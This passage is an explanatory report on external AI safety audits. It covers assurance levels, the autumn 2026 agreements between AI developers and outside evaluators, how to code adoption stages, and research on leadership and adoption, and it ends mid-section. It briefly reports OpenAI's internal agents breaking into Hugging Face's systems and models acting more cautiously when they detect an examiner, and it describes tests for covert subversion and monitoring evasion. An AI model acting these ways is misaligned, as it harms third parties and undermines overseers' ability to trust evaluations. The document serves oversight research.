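# Predicting which organisations adopt external AI safety audits

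## What an external AI safety audit is

An external AI safety audit is an assessment of an AI developer's safety claims, systems and practices by an independent body with access to non-public information. The idea comes from older industries. Accountants examine a company's private books and tell investors whether the published figures are reliable, and independent laboratories test the batteries in household appliances. AI developers have so far done most of this checking themselves. They test their models before release and describe the results, usually in a document called a system card, and customers and governments mostly have to take those results on trust. Some developers, but not all, now give outsiders access to non-public information, on terms that each developer negotiates for itself.

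### Evaluation, verification and audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest description of what an external AI safety audit would involve. It covers "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best in existence. It defines evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. Verification means confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as a stated figure for the computing power used in training. In an audit, outsiders verify the developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards.

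Suppose a developer announces that its new model cannot give useful help to someone building a biological weapon. If an outside group asks the model a few hundred biology questions and scores the answers, it is running an evaluation. If the group also obtains the developer's own test logs and checks that the company ran the tests it described, it is doing verification. An audit would include both, and would also examine whether the company's rules required a safeguard, whether the safeguard works, and who approved the release. Public discussion often blurs these differences. The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 commits them to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. That wording does not specify how much of an audit must take place.

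The definition includes access to non-public information because published results seldom contain enough detail to judge them by. A reader cannot usually tell the exact test conditions or whether the developer softened a bad result. Publishing everything would not be a good remedy. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some of its safety information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer may also use a dangerous system only internally, or give selected customers a version with fewer guardrails, and that tests of the public product reveal little about either.

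The same authors argue that auditors should examine the whole company, not just a model. They warn against "abstraction errors", which are conclusions about a company drawn from only one part of it. For example, a flagship product may be well controlled while an internal research model with wider permissions is not. A developer may connect a new tool or relax a filter after the test, so that the system in use differs from the one the auditors saw. Or the public interface may be secure while the model's weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model) are stored on a poorly defended server, where a thief could copy them and run the model without its safeguards. An auditor therefore also needs to look at computing hardware and at governance, meaning who decides on releases, how the company responds to incidents, and whether staff cut corners.

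In 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while they were still internal to OpenAI. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, has an interest in this conclusion because it is preparing to supply embedded evaluators (outside assessors who work inside the developer). But the argument about timing does not depend on that interest.

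Another weakness of testing models is that they may behave differently when they detect an examiner. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, gave models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the models tended to answer employees of AI companies more cautiously. The effects were small on average, so they are a reason for care but do not prove that testing fails.

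### How much an audit can establish

An audit can be brief or last for years, and anyone relying on the result needs to know which. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. At each higher level, auditors get more time and access and rely less on the developer's claims.

| Level | Time and access | What an outsider can conclude | What may still escape the auditors |
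|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, some internal documents | A competent team found no glaring problem in this system | Abilities that only skilled prompting brings out; practice that departs from the paperwork; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; a partial view of the models' inner workings, decision records, interviews across departments | In the areas the team sampled, the developer ran its tests as described and followed its own release rules | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
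| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine anything | The developer has almost certainly not hidden a major training run or misstated anything important | Tampering with the monitoring tools or hardware; collusion among several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections | The developer is keeping its commitments, even on the assumption that it would cheat if it could | Methods of evasion that nobody has yet thought of; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

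The main change comes at AAL-3, where auditors start looking for concealment. At AAL-1 and AAL-2, they can catch mistakes and sloppiness, but they assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. The paper compares AAL-4 to arms control, with possible uses such as checking an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

They recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on formal statements by the company, and the authors concede that some other professions would not call this an audit. At AAL-2, which is much more demanding, auditors repeat a sample of the developer's own tests, compare written procedures with what staff describe, and check that the model they are testing is the one customers use. In January 2026, the authors expected AAL-2 to become practical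 by the middle of that year. They described AAL-3 as very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible with present methods.

They say that frontier AI auditing, in the full sense of their definition, did not yet exist at the end of 2025, but they count one review among the first AAL-1 audits. In that review, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, examined Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models, including the company's methods, test results and descriptions of safeguards. The scale is still a proposal, and several of its authors work for organisations that could end up doing the auditing. Its authors want funders to study the open question of whether two teams auditing at the same level would reach the same conclusion.

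### Who takes part

An external AI safety audit involves a developer, which trains frontier models or significantly extends what they can do, and an assessor. The best-known assessors are small, specialised non-profits: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, and SecureBio, which tests what models can do in biology. Governments also run their own institutes. The UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is considerably smaller. Both have tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. Commercial firms such as the consultancy Accenture have begun to enter the field, and accountants, law firms and companies that test computer security could follow. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised workforce is a few hundred people. Demand has nonetheless grown quickly. Anthropic has started to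 give a METR team employee-like access, and OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November 2026, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

An assessor's verdict is worth little if the assessor depends on the company it examines. The AI Evaluator Forum, the evaluators' own industry group, asks in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, that evaluators have no other significant business with the developer and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Accenture would struggle to meet the first condition because it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, as Tom's Guide notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Non-profits also have ties to developers. For example, METR has disclosed that free use of developers' models gives it a reason to stay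 on good terms with them. The standard warning comes from finance, where Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about as much for consulting as for auditing.

Other people rely on the result of an audit. Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who now runs a non-profit that promotes audits, expects interest from large business customers, insurers and investors (Kahn, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026). Regulators and the public also have a stake. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that the full report go to the developer's board and senior executives, and in some cases to a regulator, while everyone else gets a summary that the auditor has confirmed as fair.

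### What an audit asks of a developer

Cost is probably the smallest obstacle, at least for the largest developers. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very tentatively, that an AAL-1 engagement would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 engagement $1 million or more, with the two highest levels costing several million dollars a year. Anthropic expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide, so a company of that size could afford an audit even if these estimates were far too low. Cost might be a bigger obstacle for a small developer.

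Staff time is harder to spare. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents achieves no more than giving them none, because auditors most need access to people. At AAL-2, auditors interview staff in safety, security, policy and product teams. Employees also have to set up the auditors' access, answer follow-up questions and check the draft report for factual errors.

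The developer must find and release documents that it wrote for internal use, such as incident reports, risk assessments, records of release decisions and accounts of how it used its computing power. It may also have to provide versions of a model without safeguards, because nobody can measure the worst a model could do if it refuses to answer. The work also takes time just before release, when the developer has the least to spare. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard among evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. NPR found that SecureBio and OpenAI had agreed on five days for testing OpenAI's Astra model before release, and that SecureBio got four. A full audit before every major release would delay launches much more than a single evaluation like that one.

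Any outsider with this kind of access could leak confidential information. Assessors often work for several competing developers and could unintentionally pass knowledge from one to another. Companies can reduce this risk by keeping auditors on the premises or on company-issued computers, binding them to confidentiality, and dividing the work so that no one auditor sees everything. Firms negotiating mergers already use similar arrangements. Concern about leaks can still strain relations with assessors. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and two of them said they believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes their account. One of the two wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.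 If he is right, auditors at OpenAI will find it harder to get honest interviews.

Finally, the developer loses some control over what the public learns about it. The AI Evaluator Forum wants assessors to keep full editorial control and to be open about their methods, findings and access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has offered somewhat less. Assessors may publish their findings, and the company may not remove one merely because it is unfavourable, but it may redact material that is proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, told Krywko that such redactions will depend on politics and commerce. Even on Anthropic's terms, a developer could pay for a report that damages it.

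But audits may also benefit developers. Brundage and colleagues expect audited developers to find faults before they become expensive, win the trust of cautious customers, and have better evidence if a case comes to court. These expectations come partly from other industries and are not measured results from AI developers.

### The prediction question

An audit on these terms requires a developer to be both willing and able. Even if its chief executive promises full access, a company has little to show an auditor if it never recorded why it released a model or never properly tracked its computing power. Another company may have thorough records and a secure room for auditors but refuse because it fears the report. A developer may also host auditors for months and then change nothing. Forecasters therefore need to estimate, from what an outsider can observe about a developer today, how likely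 it is to accept an audit and to use the findings.

No published study appears to have tested possible predictors statistically across AI developers, and much of the relevant evidence comes from hospitals, factories and other regulated firms. These predictors fall into four groups. Leadership is whether the people who can commit the company want outside scrutiny, and still want it when a release is at stake. Readiness is whether staff share a commitment to the change and a belief that they can carry it out. Prior practice is what the developer has already done with outside testers and their findings, which affects how well it can use an auditor's report. Outside pressure from laws, customers, insurers, investors or a public scandal may lead a developer to accept an audit whatever its own people think.

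## How to tell whether a developer has adopted an audit

Testing whether leadership or readiness predicts adoption requires a record of which developers have adopted audits. This record is hard to compile because a chief executive can promise an audit months before anyone signs a contract, and an assessor can sign a contract and then see very little. If a study counted both cases as adoption, its results would mostly show what predicts announcements. Researchers can avoid this by dividing the path from promise to change into five stages and looking for separate evidence of each.

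### Five stages and their evidence

| Stage | What an outsider can observe | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Public pledge | A dated statement about what the company itself will do | A call for the whole industry to accept audits |
| 2. Signed agreement | A named assessor, a date and at least some of the terms, preferably from both sides | "Early discussions" or an intention to agree |
| 3. Access granted | The assessor's staff have started work and can see non-public systems | The developer's account of access it plans to give |
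| 4. Independent publication | A report whose conclusions the developer had no power to block | A report that the developer had to approve |
| 5. Practice changed in response | A specific change that follows a specific finding, and that an outsider has checked | A promise to fix something, or a reworded document |

Adoption means that a developer has decided to submit to an audit and has an agreement in force, so it begins at stage 2. Absorption, where the findings change what the developer does, is stage 5.

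Stage 4 is easy to miscode because assessors publish under very different conditions. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post, so METR published its findings but not independently. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, spent three weeks in July and August testing how OpenAI monitors its AI agents. They gave OpenAI the right to redact their public summary and could not disclose those redactions on their own authority, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. A coder should therefore record whether the assessor may say that something is missing, because readers can allow for a gap only if they know about it.

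The same pilot shows why stage 5 is hard to confirm. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the fixes. OpenAI was also expanding the monitoring system while they worked, so some improvements might have happened anyway. The right entry is probably "change reported, not verified". A revised document is even weaker evidence, because describing a risk more accurately does not reduce it. In May, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to amend its February risk report after METR reviewed it, which is a sign that Anthropic took the criticism seriously.

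Adoption should be coded for each agreement rather than for the company as a whole. A developer can give one assessor a desk and a laptop while requiring another to get permission to publish, and a single score would hide that difference. The date of each stage should also be recorded, because a developer that has not reached stage 4 may have signed only recently.

### Decoupling

Sociologists have long studied organisations that stop at the early stages. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often take on formal structures because the people they depend on expect them, whether or not the structures help with the work. When such a structure gets in the way, managers keep it on paper and let staff carry on as before, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. They also argued that decoupling lasts only if nobody looks closely, so decoupled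 organisations tend to avoid inspection. One of their examples is hospitals, which keep track of the patients they treat but would rather not know their cure rates.

An audit differs from a safety policy, which a company can publish and ignore, because an audit is itself an inspection. A developer that doesn't follow its own policy therefore has a particular reason to refuse an audit, or to accept one and narrow its scope until the auditors cannot see the gap. This is an inference from Meyer and Rowan's theory, not a finding about AI developers, which they could not have studied.

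Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell reviewed the later research in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012) and distinguished two failures. In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation adopts a rule but does not follow it. In means–ends decoupling, it follows the rule, but the rule does little to achieve its goal. They expected means–ends decoupling to become more common as outsiders monitor organisations more closely, because managers can no longer ignore a policy but can still comply in ways that achieve little. Their evidence, too, comes from organisations other than AI developers.

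If a developer promised employee-like access and never provided it, evidence at stages 2 and 3 would expose this policy–practice decoupling. Means–ends decoupling would be harder to detect, because the assessors would have their desks and laptops and their reports would come out on time, but the models would be no safer. Only stage 5 evidence bears on this, and even then a developer might fix every small flaw on the list and leave the main risk unaddressed.

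Counting pledges overstates adoption because a pledge takes little effort and earns public credit immediately, while the burdens of an audit come later. Of the six companies that signed the White House Accord, only Anthropic and OpenAI had announced embedded assessments under signed agreements by late November, and only Anthropic had announced that outsiders were working with something like an employee's access. A study that measured adoption by pledges would have counted three times as many adopters as one that used agreements. It would also have had little variation to explain, because it would have given most of the largest American developers the same score.

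However, a gap between pledge and contract does not prove decoupling, because contracts that cover trade secrets take time to negotiate. Anthropic's chief executive made his pledge on 12 September, and METR's access began about a month later. OpenAI took about two months to announce agreements. A developer that has signed nothing after two months may be stalling or just slow.

### The autumn 2026 agreements, field by field

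Anthropic announced METR's employee-like access on 15 October 2026. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, which carries a Reuters report. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages staff to share information with them as they would with an alignment colleague (alignment concerns whether models pursue the goals their developers intend). Anthropic withholds the architecture of its models because METR's staff may also work for other companies, but says it will generally try to share such details after an internal review when the stakes justify it. The six also work apart from METR colleagues who have other projects with Anthropic.

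Press accounts differ on the redaction rules. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as the categories that Anthropic may redact, while CNA and Clubic list them as things that METR cannot see. If METR cannot see this material, the rules limit what it can discover as well as what it can tell others.

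METR's terms are also not Anthropic's standard terms. The company is developing three tiers:

- At the first tier, an evaluator investigates a narrow question and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is at this tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.
- At the second, evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public.
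- At the third, evaluators have employee-like access and similar publication rights. METR is the only one there so far.

Anthropic's arrangement with Faculty, the AI business of Accenture, is at an early stage.

OpenAI announced quite different agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research will examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers. As Mowshowitz quotes the plan, Apollo will test four claims: that training did not encourage such subversion, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it.

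Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment evaluations to see how well they capture behaviour such as deception. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. There is only preliminary agreement on a second METR assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training.

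The table records the same fields for each of the five arrangements. The terms of each arrangement come from the parties' announcements where these are specific, and otherwise from press reports.

| Field | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with Apollo | OpenAI with Transluce | OpenAI with METR | OpenAI with Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six | Number unknown; OpenAI approves them | Unknown | Unknown |
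| Duration | Unknown | Four months | Six weeks from early December | Unknown | Unknown |
| Systems open | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors see, except customer data, privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, including unreleased ones, training data and monitoring systems; OpenAI may withhold items for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; selected evaluations, transcripts and safety documents | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | "Deep access", not defined further |
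| Access to employees | Staff encouraged to talk as to a colleague | Approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others | Not mentioned in Transluce's terms | Unknown | Unknown |
| Right to publish | Yes; Anthropic has no veto | Two reports | One report, with no results on internal-only models | Unknown | Will publish some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
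| Redactions | Narrow, predefined categories | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Unknown | Unknown |
| What the assessor may say about its limits | May dispute redactions publicly without revealing their content | May explain how redactions and refused confirmations affect its conclusions | May report refused requests and whether restrictions affected its conclusions | Unknown | Unknown |

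Apollo may publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that a team skipped a safety test, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence, such as test records. If OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumour, but it also gives the company some control over the use of evidence that written records are least likely to contain.

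Transluce faces a different restriction. It explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but may publish nothing about such models. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were internal at the time, so the public will not see Transluce's results on the kind of model involved in the best-known incident. The Safety and Security Committee, an oversight body of the OpenAI Foundation's board, will receive the full findings. Transluce can also take disputes directly to that committee, and Transluce will report which requests for further access OpenAI refused.

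OpenAI's terms also allow for a delay before publication. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for "responsible disclosure periods", and OpenAI's September principles would give developers time to fix problems before a report comes out, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. The delay is sensible for a security hole that an attacker could use, but it means a report may come out well after the finding, which a coder should allow for at stage 4.

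Goodfire's agreement with OpenAI may not count as adoption, because Goodfire will mainly supply findings to OpenAI's own researchers rather than to outsiders. Mowshowitz thinks it looks like contract work. Leaving it out would lower a count of agreements but would not change OpenAI's status, because the agreements with Apollo and Transluce are enough for stage 2.

### How the terms compare with the evaluators' minimum conditions

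The AI Evaluator Forum's letter of September 2026 sets out five minimum conditions. Two are the independence and openness already described. Openness here includes direct contact with the board and redactions that are time-limited and made for only a few purposes. The developer should also bring in several organisations with different expertise, protect evaluators from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding, and give them the same access as highly privileged employees.

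METR and Transluce are fairly independent. METR states on its *Featured Research* page that it takes no payment for its evaluations, apart from free use of models. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, and OpenAI covers its computing costs. Goodfire's independence is less clear. Mowshowitz relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Accenture's business with Anthropic raises a similar doubt about its independence.

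OpenAI has four embedded organisations, more than Anthropic, but all four work on alignment and safeguards. Anthropic has only one assessor with deep access, but it also has SecureBio working on biological and chemical risks. So each company meets part of the condition on breadth.

The two companies differ most on access and redaction. The letter's signatories allow exceptions to employee-level access only for the data of customers and other third parties. Anthropic goes further by also excluding model architecture, but its terms are otherwise close. Transluce says its access at OpenAI is not comparable to an employee's. The signatories would also allow redactions only for purposes such as protecting intellectual property, privacy and security, whereas OpenAI may ask Transluce to remove any non-public information. OpenAI does better on contact with the board, because Transluce can reach the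 oversight committee directly. It is unknown whether METR has a similar route at Anthropic, or whether any of the agreements protects assessors from retaliation.

Neither company therefore meets all five conditions. Some signatories lead or work for evaluation organisations and would benefit from more access and firmer protection. The conditions are still useful for coding because they predate the agreements, so nobody could have written them to fit one company's terms.

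### Criticism, and how the companies bargained

OpenAI's announcement drew immediate criticism because its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-like access in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said this matters because employees help outsiders find their blind spots (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Assessors who may speak only to approved staff learn mostly about problems the company already expects to discuss.

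Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises OpenAI for giving each assessor different terms and for approving team members in many cases. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the assessors' own announcements describe largely the same restrictions. The article also cites a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that METR's work will be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. In October, METR asked for access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

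OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. The first point is only partly convincing. No binding standard exists, and the forum's signatories want their conditions codified, but both they and METR had published detailed proposals before OpenAI announced its terms. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, and its terms will indicate whether access is growing as OpenAI expects.

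Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. According to CNA, a person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had since become more open. This is a reason to code final terms rather than reported bargaining positions. It is also risky to treat the terms as a pure measure of a company's attitude, because they depend partly on what the assessor would accept.

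In both cases the developer chose its assessors. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for a public authority, and the bank cannot pick a different one.

### Where other developers stand

Few other developers have announced anything beyond a pledge. Google, Meta and xAI signed the White House Accord. The forum's letter also links to statements by the heads of Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft, which it lists as company calls for embedded evaluators. Such a call may not be a promise about the speaker's own company, so it is doubtful that Microsoft belongs at stage 1.

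Google and Meta have previously gone further than making a pledge. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes how they, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, took part in METR's risk assessment exercise in February and March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and later approved which non-public information METR could disclose, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR designed the exercise to be repeatable, but it is unknown whether Google or Meta has agreed to another round. xAI has given METR access and computing credits, but the terms are also unknown.

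The position on 28 November 2026 was as follows. "Unknown" means there is no public sign of an agreement, though a private one may exist.

| Developer | Pledge or call | Agreement in force | Highest stage under a current agreement or pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive's pledge; Accord | METR, with SecureBio and Accenture on narrower terms | 3 |
| OpenAI | Chief executive's pledge; Accord | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR, Transluce | 2; start of access unconfirmed |
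| Google | Accord; call by the head of Google DeepMind | Unknown | 1 |
| Meta | Accord | Unknown | 1 |
| xAI | Accord; call by its head | Unknown | 1 |
| Microsoft | Call by its chief executive; did not sign the Accord | Unknown | 1 at most |
| Amazon | Did not sign the Accord; otherwise unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Mistral | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

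The bottom rows may reflect the language and reach of the available reporting as much as the companies' behaviour. Anyone who fits a statistical model to this table should treat "unknown" as missing data, because scoring it as a refusal would make every trait that American developers share look like a predictor of adoption.

### The stages still ahead

No agreement from autumn 2026 appears to have reached stage 4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, came from work that began earlier in the year and is separate from the embedded programme, according to a statement by Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The terms of that earlier work were also looser for Anthropic. The company could redact any non-public information,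 and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to the report. Using the report's redaction rules to code the October agreement would therefore give the wrong result.

The report is still useful evidence about publication at Anthropic. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* recounts that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that the company's public risk report from August "overall understates" the acceleration. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public and had reason to dislike that sentence, yet METR was free to publish it. But the redactions prevent other researchers from checking much of the reasoning. McCandlish accepts this drawback, arguing that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could have helped competitors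 to speed up too.

It may also provide an early test of stage 5. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks that Anthropic has already crossed a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing risk as its models improve. McCandlish has promised a report on where Anthropic stands against that policy, along with new safety and security measures. To count as absorption, those measures would have to be a response to something METR found, not merely come out after its report.

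Evidence from the embedded agreements will take longer. Transluce's six weeks will end around mid-January 2027. If Apollo started when OpenAI made its announcement, its four months will end around mid-March, although it may publish the first of its two reports sooner. METR has given no public date for its first report as an embedded evaluator at Anthropic, but it has promised to describe the limits on its work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Until these reports appear and the companies have had time to respond, a forecaster can use the autumn agreements to study which companies sign and on what terms, but not which ones change their practices as a result.

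## What leaders' attitudes predict

The two companies with signed agreements for embedded assessments, Anthropic and OpenAI, were also the only ones whose chief executives had promised such assessments at their own companies. A leader's attitude may therefore help to predict whether a company signs an agreement. It may not help much to predict the terms, because the two chief executives made nearly the same promise but their companies then gave assessors quite different access.

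### How leaders can affect an audit

Leaders decide which takes priority when an audit and a product launch fall in the same weeks. They can provide money and, more importantly, free up the engineers who have to set up access and answer questions. If a department objects that a document is too sensitive to show outsiders, usually only someone senior can overrule it.

Leaders also show staff whether it is safe to be candid. Employees deciding how much to tell an assessor will probably look at what happened to the last colleague who spoke frankly. If that colleague lost their job, a memo encouraging openness will not persuade them. A determined chief executive can commit the organisation to an audit almost alone, but honest interviews and real fixes depend on many other people. Leaders' attitudes should therefore be better at predicting whether an organisation agrees to an audit than whether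 its staff speak openly and it fixes the problems found.

### Upper echelons theory

Donald Hambrick and Phyllis Mason set out the best-known theory of how leaders shape organisations in *Upper Echelons* (1984). They argued that executives face more information than they can take in, so they look at only part of it, notice only some of what they look at, and interpret that through their own experience and values. A company's choices therefore partly reflect the people at the top. For example, an executive who rose through research might see an auditor's questions about deceptive models as useful science, while one from sales might see mainly a delay. Because executives rarely agree to psychological tests, Hambrick and Mason suggested using visible traits such as age, education and career history as rough substitutes. They also recommended studying the whole top team, not just the chief executive.

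The main objection is that organisations choose their leaders and then constrain them. If a cautious board hires a cautious chief executive, the company's caution may come from the board. Stanley Lieberson and James O'Connor studied 167 large American companies over 20 years in *Leadership and Organizational Performance* (1972). Changes of leader accounted for roughly 7% of the variation in sales and 15% of the variation in profit margins, much less than differences between companies and industries did.

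Later studies tried to separate the influence of leaders from that of their companies. In *Managing with Style* (2003), Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar followed about 500 executives who had moved between firms and found that they tended to take their habits on investment and debt with them. But boards may have hired them because of those habits. Edward Fee, Charles Hadlock and Joshua Pierce tested this in *Managers with and without Style* (2013) by studying chief executives who left for reasons such as death or illness. Company policy changed no more than usual after these departures, but it changed considerably when boards deliberately replaced a leader. This is fairly strong evidence that boards hire leaders for their habits, though it concerns financial decisions at ordinary companies, not audits at AI developers.

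Hambrick and Sydney Finkelstein later gave a partial answer, arguing that leaders matter more when they have more discretion, meaning freedom to choose among courses of action. By that standard, the founders who still run AI developers should matter a great deal. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta. Demis Hassabis has less discretion because he runs Google DeepMind, a part of Google, and cannot commit the parent company on his own.

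A leader's attitude can help a forecaster predict whether an organisation will adopt external audits even if the board is the real cause of the decision, just as a barometer helps to predict rain. But a funder who pays to change leaders' minds will increase adoption only if those attitudes affect the decision.

At AI developers, the influence of leaders' attitudes is hard to separate from that of staff attitudes, because leaders attract people who agree with them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic recruited joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. If he is right, Anthropic's openness to assessors reflects its staff as well as its chief executive, and a new leader might find it hard to reverse.

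### Measuring attitudes and leadership

Health researchers have measured attitudes more directly than Hambrick and Mason proposed. Gregory Aarons published the Evidence-Based Practice Attitude Scale in 2004 to find out how mental health workers felt about adopting treatments backed by research. It has 15 items, which respondents rate from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("to a very great extent"). The items fall into four groups:

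- **Requirements:** would the respondent adopt a new treatment if a supervisor, employer or government required it?
- **Appeal:** would they adopt it if it made sense to them, or if colleagues liked it?
- **Openness:** do they like trying new methods, including ones that follow a manual?
- **Divergence:** do they think research-based treatments are of little practical use, and that experience matters more?

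Researchers average the items in each group. For the total score, they reverse the Divergence items so that a higher number means a more favourable attitude. The group scores are useful because people can reach the same total for different reasons. An adapted version could distinguish an AI executive who would accept an audit only if the law required it from one who would want it anyway.

The Implementation Leadership Scale, which Aarons, Mark Ehrhart and Lauren Farahnak published in 2014, covers behaviour. Staff rate their immediate manager on 12 items, again from 0 to 4. The items are in four groups of three, covering whether the manager is proactive (for example, by making a plan and removing obstacles), knows the new practice well, supports staff who use it, and perseveres when problems arise. The total score is the average of the four group scores. The researchers developed the scale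 with 459 clinicians in 93 mental health programmes.

No published study appears to have used either scale to predict audits at AI developers. The attitude scale would be hard to use with chief executives, who could easily guess which answers would look good. Ratings by staff would be more informative, but a company that disliked scrutiny could refuse to allow the survey. Outside forecasters therefore mostly have to rely on what leaders say in public, which is a poorer measure than either scale.

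### What the leadership studies found

Organisations of many kinds tend to adopt more new practices when their managers favour change. In *Organizational Innovation* (1991), Fariborz Damanpour combined the results of 23 studies and found an average correlation of about 0.27 between innovation and managers' attitudes to change. Squared, that is about 7% of the variation in innovation. Technical knowledge had a stronger correlation with innovation, about 0.47. These figures are averages over different kinds of innovation, and a correlation cannot rule out that successful changes made managers more favourable to change.

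Nathaniel Williams and colleagues (2020) provide better evidence in *Testing a Theory of Strategic Implementation Leadership*, which followed the same organisations over time. They surveyed 496 clinicians in 30 children's mental health clinics in three waves over five years. They compared each clinic with itself, which removed the influence of clinic characteristics that didn't change. Clinics whose immediate managers improved from low to high leadership scores also improved on "implementation climate", meaning how far staff think the organisation expects, supports and rewards the new practice. The difference was large, at 0.92 standard deviations. Clinics with a better climate then increased their use of research-backed treatments by 0.55 standard deviations.

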